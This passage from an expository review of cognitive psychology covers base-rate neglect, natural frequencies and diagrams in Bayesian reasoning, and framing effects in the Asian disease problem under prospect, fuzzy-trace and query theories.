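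An older data set has the same pattern. Kopp (2025), in *Cognitive biases as Bayesian probability weighting in context*, reanalysed answers collected in 1988 from 48 people at the University of Constance, who each solved 12 problems. The base rates averaged 15%, and the evidence was 77.5% accurate on average. The table gives the share of people whose answers came within three points of each number on problems that had one ball or one witness and used probabilities.

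| Answer close to | Urn problem | Standard cab problem |
|---|---|---|
| The base rate | 35% | 23% |
| The correct answer | 29% | 2% |
| The accuracy of the evidence | 25% | 60% |
| None of these | 10% | 15% |

Fewer than a third of participants came close to the right answer to the urn problem, but the average answer was 38%, the same as the average correct answer. The averages alone would therefore make it look as if people had combined the numbers almost perfectly. When participants read about three balls of the same colour instead of one, the correct answer rose to 88%, but their average answer fell slightly to 36%.

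These clusters might reflect the particular numbers in a few famous problems. Most earlier studies used very low base rates, high hit rates and low false positive rates. Stengard, Juslin and colleagues (2022), in *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect*, tested a much wider range and fitted models to each participant separately. They found one group that almost entirely ignored the base rate and another that almost fully used it. Bayes' rule best described the second group. The first group's answers fitted a model that adds the numbers together, each with its own weight, so even a low value of b would misdescribe how these people reached their answers.

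A group's average weight may not match the weight that any member uses. Suppose half of a group answers 80% to the standard cab problem and the other half answers 41%. Their average is about 61%, which implies a base-rate weight b of 0.55, but everyone in the group has a b of either 0 or 1. Similarly, the average of 52% in the urn problem of Bordalo and colleagues fits a person who uses the base rate correctly and gives the evidence 85% of its proper weight. But most participants left out the base rate, the evidence or both.

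Benjamin's pooled estimates have the same limitation. They come from the average or median answer to each problem, so we can use them to predict whether a group will react too much or too little, but not how its members differ.

### Attention to one number at a time

Bordalo and colleagues attribute the clusters to what people pay attention to. In their model, a person notices only some features of a problem and calculates correctly from those. The urn problem then has four likely answers.

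| What the person notices | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which urn the computer chose | 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75) | 25% |
| The colour of the ball | 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20) | 80% |
| Both | 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.15) | 57% |
| Neither | One of two urns | 50% |

People can also reach 80% by noticing that the ball matches the main colour of urn A. This resemblance between the evidence and the hypothesis is close to what Kahneman and Tversky called representativeness. But in this model, resemblance is only one of several features that compete for attention, so people do not always rely on it.

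Which features people notice depends on salience (how strongly a feature draws attention) and on chance differences between people. Salience has two parts, prominence (how much the wording emphasises a feature) and contrast (how sharply the feature favours one hypothesis over the other). Contrast is the difference between the two probabilities divided by their sum. In the urn problem it is 0.50 for the choice of urn and 0.60 for the colour of the ball, but only 0.14 for both together, because 0.20 and 0.15 are nearly equal. The correct approach therefore has much less contrast than either approach that leaves out a number.

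To test the effect of contrast, the researchers set the base rate at 15% and raised the share of green balls in urn A from 70% to 90%, with urn B the mirror image. If people combined the numbers with fixed weights, everyone's answer should have gone up. Instead, the share of people who answered with the base rate fell from 33% to 23%, and the share who answered with the accuracy of the evidence rose from 16% to 23%. The stronger evidence led more people to leave out the base rate, while others still left out the evidence.

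To test prominence, they changed only the wording. One version named the urns after their main colours and said that a marble matched its urn about 80% of the time. The ratio of people who answered with the accuracy of the evidence to people who answered with the base rate was 0.8 with the original wording and 2.2 with the new wording. For the cab problem, they did the opposite and called the witness "very unreliable", though still right about 80% of the time. More people answered with the base rate as a result.

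This may explain why cabs and urns produce different errors. Saying that a witness "can correctly identify" the colours describes whether the report matches the cab, whereas the urn problem describes the contents of each urn. Esponda and colleagues described their test in similar terms to the witness, and many of their participants ignored the base rate even without a witness or a story.

The researchers measured attention by asking people to explain their answers, which a language model classified, and then by having them choose from a list what they had considered. People who chose only the selection of the urn were 42 percentage points more likely to answer with the base rate. Those who chose only the colour or the match were 41 points more likely to answer with the accuracy of the evidence. Those who chose both the urn and the colour were 13 points more likely to give an answer close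 to the correct one.

These reports came after the answers, so some people may have picked whatever justified the number they had just given. The changes between versions are stronger evidence, because attention and answers changed together when the researchers altered the problem. In the version about matching colours, the share of people who reported noticing only the match rose from 7% to 18%, and the share who reported noticing both the urn and the colour fell from 22% to 4%. But part of this shift could have come from people repeating the word "matched", which they had just read.

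The model also gives a different account of why people respond too little to large, mixed samples. Five green balls and four blue ones are as informative as one green ball, so the correct answer is still 57%. But 40% of people answered with the base rate after seeing the nine balls, compared with 27% after the single ball. With so many balls to consider and no clear majority, more people ignored the sample. Two green balls should have raised the answer to 84%, but the average was about 53%, hardly higher than after one.

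Bordalo and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a fair coin is more likely to produce a mixed sequence than an equally long run of heads. When the sequences had two flips, 55% of people correctly judged a mixed one and a run of heads equally likely. With six flips, only 41% did. Bordalo and colleagues attribute this to contrast, since getting half heads and getting all heads differ much more in probability over six flips than over two. The attention measures support this less clearly. When people explained their answers, slightly more mentioned the share of heads for the longer sequences, but slightly fewer chose it from the list, and chance could explain either difference.

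A weakness of the model is that it has no theory of prominence. The researchers chose which features to include and judged which wording would make a feature stand out, then checked that judgment with the attention measures. This makes it hard to predict the answers to a new problem before testing it, a complaint Gigerenzer also made about representativeness. For example, the researchers suggest that people do better on the accident version of the cab problem because its base rate is more prominent. Kopp tried a similar version, with a base rate for drivers involved in hit-and-run accidents, and found no improvement: the average answer was 65%, compared with 60% for the standard problem. His participants had solved many similar problems, which may have reduced the effect of the wording, but the model can't be used to predict by how much.

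### When the question leaves out the alternative

The model predicted an error that Bordalo and colleagues believe nobody had documented before. The original urn question was how likely it was that the ball came from urn A rather than urn B. A new version left urn B out of the question. People who forget about urn B may answer with the chance that the computer picks urn A and draws a green ball from it, which is 25% × 80% = 20%.

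The share of people who answered 20% rose from 7% to 19%, and fewer people mentioned urn B when explaining their reasoning. An answer of 20% is below the base rate, so these people thought urn A was less likely after seeing evidence in its favour. Unlike people who neglect the base rate, they used both numbers, but they overlooked that a green ball was even less likely to be drawn from urn B.

In terms of Bayes' rule, they had calculated P(H) × P(D|H) but had not divided by P(D), the overall chance of a green ball. Grether's model cannot represent this omission, because P(D) cancels when the rule is written in odds. Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, proposes a model that keeps it, with one weight for each base rate:

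judgment = P(D|H) × P(H)ᵘ / P(D)ᵛ

Here u is the weight on how common the outcome is, and v is the weight on how common the evidence is. Both are 1 under Bayes' rule. A low u is ordinary base-rate neglect. A low v would make common evidence seem more informative than it is. Suppose one symptom occurs in 24 patients, 18 of whom have a disease, and another occurs in 8 patients, 6 of whom have it. For each symptom, 75% of the patients have the disease, but someone who neglects to divide by the number of patients with each symptom will think the first is a better sign of it. Experiments on how people learn associations have found this tendency, called the cue-density effect, since the 1980s.

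Shavit shows that the type of question determines whether researchers can measure v. If people see one symptom and choose between two diseases, P(D) is the same for both, so v has no effect on the choice. If they instead rate how strongly a symptom indicates a disease, v affects the rating. The proposal's central prediction is that u and v can vary separately, so that a person may correct for one base rate and not the other. Nobody has tested this yet. The answers of 20% in the urn experiment fit u = 1 and v = 0, but they also fit the simpler explanation that people forgot about urn B.

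## Natural frequencies and other ways of presenting the numbers

Models such as Grether's describe how people weigh the numbers in a problem. Another line of research changes how the problem presents those numbers, and it has produced the best-known remedy for base-rate neglect. Here is the screening problem with counts in place of percentages:

- Of 10,000 women who attend screening, 100 have breast cancer.
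- Of these 100 women, 80 test positive.
- Of the 9,900 women without breast cancer, 950 also test positive.

Of the 1,030 women who test positive, 80 have cancer, or 7.8%. Psychologists call counts like these natural frequencies. They all come from one imagined sample, so they already reflect the base rate.

### Which steps disappear

When the problem gives percentages, the solver has to subtract 1% from 100%, multiply 1% by 80% and 99% by 9.6%, add the two products, and divide the first product by their sum. The solver only has to add and divide when the problem gives counts, because whoever wrote it has already done the subtraction and multiplications.

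Gigerenzer and Hoffrage imagine an experienced doctor in a society without writing. She has seen 1,000 people, and 10 of them had a certain disease. Eight of those 10 had a particular symptom, as did 95 of the other 990. When a new patient arrives with the symptom, she needs to remember only the 8 and the 95 to estimate the chance that the patient has the disease. She can forget how common the disease is, because a rare disease will have given her few cases to remember. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage call this way of learning natural sampling. They therefore consider neglect of base rates "perfectly rational" for someone who learns this way.

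Counts lose this advantage if they come from groups whose sizes were fixed in advance. Suppose a researcher tests 100 women with cancer and 100 without, and finds 80 positives in the first group and about 10 in the second. Then 80 of the 90 positives, or 89%, are true, which is the same answer a person gets by ignoring the base rate. Percentages have the same problem, because "80% of women with cancer" and "9.6% of women without cancer" each describe a group as if it had 100 members. Gigerenzer (2011), in *What are natural frequencies?*, calls this normalising. It removes the base rate, which the solver then has to put back by multiplying. One can recognise natural frequencies by adding up the four possible results. In the original example, 80 true positives, 20 missed cancers, 950 false alarms and 8,950 correct negatives add up to the 10,000 women tested, while the four matching percentages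 add up to 200%.

A second, smaller study by Gigerenzer and Hoffrage supports this account. Fifteen students each solved 72 problems. Half the problems gave the probability for one person ("the probability is 80% that she will test positive") and half gave percentages of a group ("80% of women with cancer test positive"). Group percentages did not help. The students used a correct method in 60 of 540 answers with group percentages and 66 of 540 with probabilities.

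The distinction also explains an apparent contradiction in medical research. In 2011 a Cochrane review concluded that people understood natural frequencies better than probabilities, while a trial in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* concluded that natural frequencies were not the best way to describe a treatment's benefits and harms. Gigerenzer points out that the trial compared statements such as "2% of people who took the drug had diarrhoea" and "20 in every 1,000". Neither statement requires any calculation, so there was none for counts to simplify.

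A drawback of counts is that each set holds for only one base rate. Hefter and colleagues cite an example from the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, about a rapid coronavirus test with a hit rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 2%. If 5 of 10,000 people are infected, 4 of them test positive along with 200 healthy people, so 2% of the positives are true. If 1,000 are infected, the counts become 800 and 180, and 82% of the positives are true. The test's hit rate and false positive rate are the same in both cases, but someone has to work out new counts whenever the infection rate changes.

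### How many people get the right answer

In their main study, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 15 problems, including the mammogram and cab problems, to 60 students at the University of Salzburg who did not know Bayes' theorem. The students wrote down their working, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched Bayes' rule after rounding and the working showed a valid method. The table, calculated from the published totals, shows what the students did when a problem gave the base rate, hit rate and false positive rate.

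| Method | Probabilities | Natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule, or a sound shortcut | 16% | 46% |
| Gave the hit rate, or a figure close to it | 23% | 12% |
| Subtracted the false positive rate from the hit rate | 7% | 1% |
| Multiplied the base rate by the hit rate and stopped | 9% | 4% |
| Gave the base rate | 1% | 3% |
| Other or unclear | 44% | 33% |

Students who gave the hit rate as their answer, or subtracted the false-positive rate from it, ignored the base rate. These answers fell from 30% of the total to 13% when the problem used counts. Some of the unclear answers may also have reflected base-rate neglect.

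Other versions required even less calculation. In one, 103 of every 1,000 women test positive and 8 of every 1,000 have cancer and test positive, so the answer is 8 out of 103. Students solved 50% of such problems, compared with 28% when the same information came as probabilities. Half the answers were wrong even though the problem stated both numbers needed. In about a third, the student gave the equivalent of 8 in 1,000, or a figure close to it. These students had used the base rate but had not divided by the number of women who test positive, the same omission that produced answers of 20% in the urn problem of Bordalo and colleagues.

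Later studies found lower success rates. In *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, McDowell and Jacobs (2016) set out to reconcile twenty years of research on natural frequencies. Their full meta-analysis appeared in 2017. According to *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*, it found that across 35 studies, about 24% of answers were correct with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities. Even with natural frequencies, then, about three-quarters of answers were wrong. The Salzburg students may have done better partly because they took their time. Their first session lasted 73 minutes on average, and they had to write out their reasoning.

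Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, examined the mistakes people make with counts. Many converted the counts back into percentages, which made the calculation harder again. Weber and colleagues call this "frequency phobia". Some people may distrust a solution that needs only counting because school and university teach them to treat probability problems as exercises with percentages and formulas.

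Natural frequencies also help doctors. In *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences* (1998), Hoffrage and Gigerenzer asked 48 physicians in Munich and Düsseldorf to interpret four diagnostic tests. The physicians were right in 10% of cases when given probabilities and 46% when given natural frequencies. *Statistical illiteracy undermines informed shared decision making* (Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer, 2008) says that with natural frequencies the doctors' confusion "largely disappeared" and most of them got the answer right. This may well be true of the bowel cancer screening problem it was describing, but across all four problems fewer than half the answers were right with natural frequencies.

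Gigerenzer tested a group of 160 gynaecologists on a version of the mammogram problem before and after a training session. The base rate was 1%, the hit rate 90% and the false positive rate 9%, so about 9% of women with a positive result have cancer. Before the session, 60% of the doctors put this share at 80% to 90%, 19% put it at 1%, and 21% were right. Afterwards, 87% could translate the percentages into counts and find the answer. Gigerenzer's *Helping Physicians Understand Screening Tests Will Improve Health Care* describes the session as a one-hour lecture, but gives the size of the group as 150.

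This tested teaching as well as a change in format. Gigerenzer mentions no comparison group or later test, so the rise from 21% to 87% doesn't show how much the counts contributed or how long the doctors remembered what they had learned. The 46% in the earlier study is a better estimate of how doctors perform when given counts without instruction.

Gigerenzer had made a stronger claim in 1991, when he wrote that the base-rate fallacy "disappeared" if the question used frequencies. His evidence came from the psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby, who had rewritten the question that Casscells and colleagues put to doctors and students at Harvard. In their version, 76% of participants gave the right answer, about 1 in 50, compared with 11 of the 60 people at Harvard. But besides changing the format, Cosmides and Tooby had stated the hit rate (which the original left out),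 explained in ordinary words what a false positive is, and stressed that a lottery had selected the 1,000 people. Any of these changes could have helped.

According to Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, the two sides largely agreed that frequencies reduce the error but disagreed about why. Kahneman and Tversky accepted the result and attributed it to cues that made it easier to see how one group includes another. The average of 24% correct answers is far too low to say that the error generally "disappeared", and even when 76% answered correctly, about one person in four was still wrong.

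### Why counts help

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave two reasons for the improvement. Counts need less arithmetic, and the mind should have evolved to work best with them, because people and other animals learned about the world by meeting events one at a time, long before anyone invented percentages. On this view, people who fail with percentages may still be able to reason about probabilities, just as a pocket calculator that fails with Roman numerals can still multiply. Cosmides and Tooby went further and proposed that evolution had produced reasoning mechanisms "designed to take frequency information as input and produce frequencies as output".

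In 2007, the psychologists Aron Barbey and Steven Sloman defended a different explanation, the nested-sets theory. On their account, counts help because they show how smaller groups fit inside larger ones. The reader can see that the 80 women who have cancer and test positive are part of a larger group of women who test positive. Once people see the groups, they are more likely to reason by a rule and less likely to accept the first answer that comes to mind. If this is right, any other format that shows the groups as clearly should work as well as counts.

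The theories overlap a good deal. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage replied that simpler arithmetic and the relations between groups were already part of their 1995 account. The remaining disagreement is over whether counts have any further advantage when another format shows the groups equally well.

A training experiment by Miroslav Sirota and others, which Fenwick and colleagues describe, tested whether training works by teaching people to translate probabilities into counts or by teaching them to see how the groups in a problem fit together. Some students learned to solve problems worded in terms of chances or risks, others learned with frequencies, and all of them had diagrams. The students who learned with frequencies should do better under the first explanation, while the wording should make no difference under the second. After training, 64% to 74% of answers were correct, and about 55% were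 correct a week later. The results were five times as probable if the wording made no difference as if it did.

That is moderate evidence for the nested-sets theory. One weakness is that "80 chances out of 10,000" has the same structure as "80 women out of 10,000". If people read chances as counts of imaginary cases, both groups of students learned with something close to natural frequencies.

Other experiments avoid this problem by varying pictures. If the mind is adapted to counting things, drawings of separate, lifelike people should help more than abstract symbols. Sirota and others varied how realistic the icons were while keeping the type of diagram the same, and found evidence in two studies that realism made no difference.

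*Interactivity Fosters Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* reports a result that neither theory fully explains. People reasoned better when they could move cards around while working on a problem, whether it used single-event probabilities or natural frequencies. Neither the countable layout of the cards nor the way the pack made every group explicit was enough to explain the improvement. Handling the cards evidently helped people work out the relations for themselves.

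Differences between people provide another test. Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer, in *Ecological rationality or nested sets?*, reason that if evolution made natural frequencies easy to process, people should handle them more or less automatically, but if people have to analyse how the groups fit together, those with stronger analytical skills should do better. Several studies have found that working memory, skill with numbers and a habit of reflecting on one's answers predict success even with natural frequencies. In Gretchen Chapman and Jingjing Liu's study of 342 college students, natural frequencies mainly helped those who were good with numbers.

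Gary Brase, who supports the evolutionary account, replies that these abilities show how well a person can turn a written problem into a form that suits the mind. That is possible, but it makes the theory hard to test, since any difference between people would then fit it.

The theory is also about experience, which written counts only summarise. Kahneman and Tversky therefore cited a study by Mark Gluck and Gordon Bower in which people diagnosed 250 imaginary patients, learning after each one whether the patient had a rare disease (25% of cases) or a common one (75%). They said that people's later estimates ignored this difference. As Collins recounts, Gigerenzer objected that Gluck and Bower had themselves described base-rate information as "not ignored, only underused". In the experiment by Esponda and colleagues, students who learned only from outcomes also came close to the right answer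 without quite reaching it, so natural sampling does not guarantee an accurate judgement.

*The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* offers a third explanation, which attributes success to the number of steps a problem requires and to how well the form of the data matches the form of the question. The usual frequency version helps in both ways because it removes steps and asks for an answer as "___ out of ___", which prompts the reader to look for two numbers. This explanation doesn't depend on evolution or a theory of groups.

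This account also fits a case in which probabilities work better. In one study, people had to give the probability that a woman both has cancer and tests positive. They answered more accurately with probabilities than with natural frequencies in three of the five kinds of text and diagram compared. In those three, the probability version showed the answer directly, while the frequency version required people to find and combine two counts. If people reasoned better with counts in general, they should have done better with them here too.

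### Tables, trees and squares

Diagrams help with either format. In the meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs, adding a diagram raised the share of correct answers from 4% to 26% with probabilities and from 24% to 47% with natural frequencies. Probabilities with a diagram worked about as well as natural frequencies alone, and natural frequencies with a diagram worked best.

A frequency tree splits the 10,000 women into 100 with cancer and 9,900 without, then splits each group by test result. It shows the 80 true positives and the 950 false positives on separate branches, so the reader still has to add them. A double tree joins the branches again below by test result, which gives the total of 1,030 positives. A 2 × 2 table gives the same totals in its margins.

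Icon arrays, or grids, show each person as a small symbol. In one study using them, most fourth-grade children found the exact answer to base-rate problems, as did most of the children with dyscalculia, a severe difficulty with arithmetic. Adults who fail the written version therefore probably have the basic ability.

The unit square represents probabilities as areas. For the screening problem, one draws a square with sides of length 1 and cuts off a strip 0.01 wide for the women with cancer. Shading 80% of the strip's height gives an area of 0.008, and shading 9.6% of the height of the rest gives 0.095. The answer is the strip's share of the shaded area. One of Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's participants, who had never learned Bayes' theorem, invented a similar method by drawing a beam and cutting pieces from each end.

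Sirock and colleagues compared the unit square, the 2 × 2 table and the formula. Their 66 students, most of them training in psychology or mathematics teaching, first built a table and a square with step-by-step prompts. They then watched a video that linked both to the formula and solved two problems with each aid. They averaged 5.48 points out of six with the square, 5.46 with the table and 4.28 with the formula. Sirock and colleagues had expected the square to do best, because its areas match the sizes of the groups, but it was no better than the simpler table. The comparison with the formula is less fair, because the students had constructed the table and the square themselves but had only watched someone explain the formula.

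The format of the numbers matters much less when people have a sufficiently helpful diagram. In another study, advanced medical students solved 80% of problems with a double tree that showed natural frequencies and 73% with one that showed probabilities. These trees already contained all the relevant numbers, so the students had to recognise the right one rather than calculate it. They also knew what a predictive value was, unlike many participants in other studies.

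### Training and how long it lasts

Outside experiments, people seldom receive the numbers as counts in a tree diagram. Hefter and colleagues gave their physicians percentages because clinical information usually comes in that form, and even the senior physicians got most of the open questions wrong. Participants who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers also did better on the diagnostic problems. But doctors need to be taught how to turn percentages into counts, because they don't learn it from reflection or experience.

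Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer compared two short courses. One taught people to put probabilities into Bayes' formula, and the other taught them to translate probabilities into counts, using a tree or a grid. Almost nobody could solve the problems beforehand. Afterwards about 60% of answers were correct in the formula group and 75% to 90% in the groups that learned counts. Five weeks later the formula group's accuracy had fallen to about 20%, while the groups that learned counts had kept nearly all their improvement.

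However, people who had learned the formula stayed about 70% accurate when the researchers offered them a reward for doing well. Some of them said in interviews that they had practised between sessions. People can evidently remember the formula if they have a reason to, but counts are easier to remember without that incentive.

The benefit was smaller in an ordinary classroom. Stephanie Kurzenhäuser and Hoffrage gave medical students a one-hour tutorial on one of the two methods. Two months later, 47% of those who had learned to use counts solved the problem, compared with 16% of those who had learned the formula. Hardly any of them could have solved it before the tutorial, so the teaching had a lasting effect.

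The best method may depend on what people already know. In *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) report a randomised trial with medical students in South Korea. Accuracy after training was about 86% with both the tree and the formula. The tree helped more if students had never studied such problems, while those who already knew the formula often did as well or better with it. Kim and colleagues suggest that people tend to stay with a familiar method even when a simpler one is available. This may also be why some of the people Weber and colleagues studied turned counts back into percentages.

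Training with counts also carries over to harder problems. After brief instruction on a single test, people trained with counts solved 73% to 81% of problems with more complex diagnostic information. Those who had learned the formula or another way of translating the numbers solved 18% to 40%. But a full tree soon becomes unmanageable, because each added test with two possible results doubles the number of branches. The bottom row has 2,048 counts with ten tests and more than two million with twenty.

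A trial with 515 law and medical students tested four computer-based courses, three using natural frequencies and one using a probability tree. All four improved performance compared with no course, and the students who were already better at mathematics gained most. Double trees helped students at every level, but the unit square was more demanding. Fenwick and colleagues conclude from such results that counts and diagrams let beginners use a method they have not yet mastered, and that people with enough mathematical training can do well without them.

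## Choices between gains and losses described in two ways

Natural frequencies change people's answers partly because they leave less to calculate. Wording can also change people's choices when both versions are equally easy to understand. The best-known example is the disease problem, which Tversky and Kahneman gave to students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia and reported in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981).

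### The disease problem

The students imagined that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that experts expected to kill 600 people. They chose between two programmes, one with a certain result and one that was a gamble. One group of 152 students read the results as numbers of people saved, and another group of 155 read them as numbers of deaths.

| Wording | Sure option | Chose it | Gamble | Chose it |
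|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people saved | 72% | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that none are | 28% |
| Deaths | 400 people die | 22% | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 78% |

The two sure options have the same result, since saving 200 of 600 people means 400 die. The two gambles are also identical, and each saves 200 people on average. A person may reasonably prefer either certainty or a chance of saving everyone, but description invariance requires the same preference under both wordings. Psychologists call the change in choices between wordings a risky-choice framing effect.

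Each student saw only one wording, so the exact share who would have switched is unknown. If the two groups were alike, between 50% and 72% of students would have taken the sure option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

Kahneman and Tversky's *Choices, Values, and Frames* (1984) reports that the effect also occurs when the same people answer both versions within a few minutes. Their conflicting answers typically puzzled them. Even after rereading the problems, they still wanted to avoid risk in the "lives saved" version and take it in the "lives lost" version, but they also wanted to be consistent. The paper therefore compares framing effects to perceptual illusions, which persist after people learn about them.

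### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky had published an explanation, prospect theory, two years before the disease problem appeared. It modifies expected utility theory, in which people multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results.

In prospect theory, people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The word "saved" suggests a reference point at which the disease kills all 600 people, so every survivor is a gain, while "die" suggests one at which nobody dies, so every death is a loss.

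A value function describes how good or bad each gain or loss seems. Its curve flattens with distance from the reference point, so the difference between gaining $10 and $20 seems larger than that between gaining $110 and $120. Saving 600 people therefore seems less than three times as good as saving 200, which favours the sure option. Losing 600 seems less than one and a half times as bad as losing 400, which favours the gamble. The function is also steeper for losses than for gains, which is called loss aversion. Most students in one sample refused to risk $10 on a coin toss unless they could win at least $30.

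A weighting function replaces each probability with a decision weight. An increase from 0% to 5%, or from 95% to 100%, seems to matter more than an increase from 30% to 35%. People give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to moderate and large ones.

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated both functions from the choices of 25 graduate students between sure amounts of money and gambles. With the median estimates, the value of a gain of size x is x^0.88, and the value of a loss of the same size is −2.25 × x^0.88. The decision weight for a probability p is:

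w(p) = p^c / [p^c + (1 − p)^c]^(1/c)

Here c is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. Applied to lives saved, the formulas give:

Sure option: 200^0.88 ≈ 106

Gamble: w(1/3) × 600^0.88 ≈ 0.336 × 278.5 ≈ 94

The sure option is worth more. For deaths, leaving out the factor of 2.25 for now, the sizes of the losses are:

Sure option: 400^0.88 ≈ 195

Gamble: w(2/3) × 600^0.88 ≈ 0.564 × 278.5 ≈ 157

The gamble is now the smaller loss. Loss aversion multiplies both figures by 2.25, which makes both options look worse but doesn't change which one a person prefers. The two halves of the effect also have different main causes. For gains, the decision weight of 0.336 is almost exactly 1/3, so the preference comes from the curve of the value function. For losses, the curve alone would make the gamble only slightly better, at 186 against 195, and most of the gamble's advantage comes from the low weight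 on a 2/3 chance.

These parameters come from choices about money and may not hold for choices about lives. Tversky and Kahneman also acknowledged that no formal theory of framing existed. Prospect theory predicts choices from a given reference point, but researchers have to infer that point from the wording of the problem.

The weighting function can produce a framing effect without any change from gains to losses. In their 1981 paper, Tversky and Kahneman described a game with a 75% chance of ending at once with no prize and a 25% chance of reaching a second stage. Before the game began, 85 people chose between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $45 for the second stage. Another 81 people chose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. The overall chances are the same in both versions, but 74% chose the $30 option in the first and 42% in the second.

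Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people ignored the first stage, which was the same whatever they chose, and treated the $30 as certain. The 1992 parameters fit this account. If people consider only the second stage, the $30 is worth 19.9 and the chance of $45 is worth 17.3. If they use the overall probabilities, the values are 5.8 and 7.4.

Marsh and Kacelnik gave starlings different reference points by training some to expect one food pellet and others to expect seven, as Kühberger recounts in a review of framing research. The birds then chose between a certain four pellets and an even chance of two or six, and their choices showed a framing effect like the human one. Reference points can therefore affect risky choices without language, though the birds learned what to expect from experience, while a reader would have to get that expectation from a single word.

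### How large the effect is

The original experiment found a difference of 50 percentage points between the two wordings. Later studies have confirmed the effect but usually found it to be about half as large.

Kühberger (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects*, collects the main estimates of the effect's size. Most are given as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Kühberger's own 1998 meta-analysis covered more than 200 results from about 30,000 participants and found an average of 0.31. It included many kinds of framing task and did not correct for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor significant results. An extended analysis in 2018 did correct for it, and the estimate rose to 0.52, although such corrections usually lower an estimate.

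Large projects that reported every result give similar figures. The Many Labs project, in which many laboratories repeated the same experiments, found an effect size (d) of 0.60. A survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries found 0.61 on a comparable scale. An effect of 0.60 roughly corresponds to 36% of people choosing an option under one wording and 64% under the other.

In problems like the original, people also choose the sure option more often when it is described as a gain. In a 1999 meta-analysis of more than 40 studies, 63% of people chose the sure gain and 41% the sure loss, a difference of 22 points. A 2022 study varied the subject, the stakes, the probabilities and the layout, and found an average difference of about 26 points.

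Nearly all these choices were hypothetical. Researchers can make the losses real by giving people money at the start and letting them lose some of it. Kühberger and others used this method to compare real with hypothetical payments. They found the usual effect with both, but only when the sums were not too small. With small sums, people took the gamble under either wording.

### Some saved or none saved

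Prospect theory assumes that people respond to the numbers, even if they distort them. According to the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd's fuzzy-trace theory, people mostly rely on the gist, a simple summary of what the numbers mean. They compare the options more exactly only if the gist is not enough to choose between them.

The gist of the first version is a choice between "some people will be saved" and "some people will be saved or none will be". Saving some is better than saving none, so people take the sure option. The gist of the second version is a choice between "some people will die" and "some people will die or none will". It is better that nobody dies than that some do, so people gamble. *When Irrational Biases Are Smart* explains that the contrast between zero and any other number matters so much in this theory because it is a difference in kind, between having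 something and having nothing.

Prospect theory and fuzzy-trace theory make different predictions if the gamble mentions only the 1/3 chance of saving 600 people and omits the chance that nobody is saved. In prospect theory, saving nobody has a value of zero, so leaving it out should make no difference. In fuzzy-trace theory, both options now have the gist "some people will be saved", so the framing effect should vanish. If the gamble instead mentions only the chance that nobody is saved, both theories predict a larger effect.

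Kühberger and Tanner ran this test in 2010 with 558 people in Europe and the United States. In *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions* (2021), Zhou, Liu and colleagues repeated it with 1,119 people in China. Both studies used four scenarios about health and the environment. The table shows how often people chose the gamble.

| Parts of the gamble mentioned | 2010, gains | 2010, losses | 2021, gains | 2021, losses |
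|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 30% | 61% | 44% | 65% |
| Only the part with lives saved or lost | 52% | 48% | 57% | 54% |
| Only the zero part | 23% | 78% | 31% | 76% |

Removing the zero eliminated the effect in both studies, as fuzzy-trace theory predicts.

A second experiment by Zhou and colleagues also bears on the weighting function, because it set the chance of saving everyone at 25%, 47% or 72%. With the 1992 parameters, the gamble should be worth 98% as much as the sure gain when the chance is 25%, but only 73% as much when it is 72%, so people should have become less willing to gamble as the chance rose. Instead, 46% gambled at 25% and 57% at 72%, and the overall effect of probability was not statistically significant. In a third experiment, making the gamble about 20% better or worse on average than the sure option made no clear difference either. People were therefore probably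 not weighing the numbers closely.

These results count against prospect theory as a full account of the disease problem, but they don't show that fuzzy-trace theory is the right explanation. Deleting the zero also changes how favourable the gamble sounds. With both parts present, the gamble mixes good news with bad, while "200 people will be saved" is entirely good and "400 people will die" is entirely bad. In 2015, the psychologists Tombu and Mandel proposed the explicated valence account, in which people compare the options on this basis, preferring good news to mixed news and mixed news to bad. Without the zero, both options are good news in one version and bad news in the other, so this account also predicts no framing effect.

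### What people consider first

Query theory, which Eric Johnson, Elke Weber and others introduced in 2007, holds that people build a preference by asking themselves a series of questions, such as what favors the first option and then what favors the second. They think of more reasons in response to the earlier questions, because recalling those reasons makes later ones harder to recall. If the word "saved" leads people to think first about the merits of certainty, they will think of fewer reasons to gamble.

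*A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (Composto, Duncan and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 27 papers. The wording of a choice changed the order of people's thoughts (d = 0.34). When experimenters changed that order themselves, the effect of the wording on choices fell from 0.92 to 0.39.

This second result is more persuasive, because changing the order of the reasons should have had little influence on the choice if people listed them only to justify a decision they had already made. But the remaining 0.39 is well above zero, so the order of thoughts explains only part of the effect. The meta-analysis also included choices between earlier and later rewards and between products with several features. Its starting figure of 0.92 is well above the usual 0.60 for the disease problem, so the same reduction may not apply to that problem.

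Query theory is compatible with prospect theory. Composto and colleagues suggest that it may describe the mental process behind loss aversion, which prospect theory represents only as a curve that is steeper for losses than for gains.

### Reading "200" as "at least 200"

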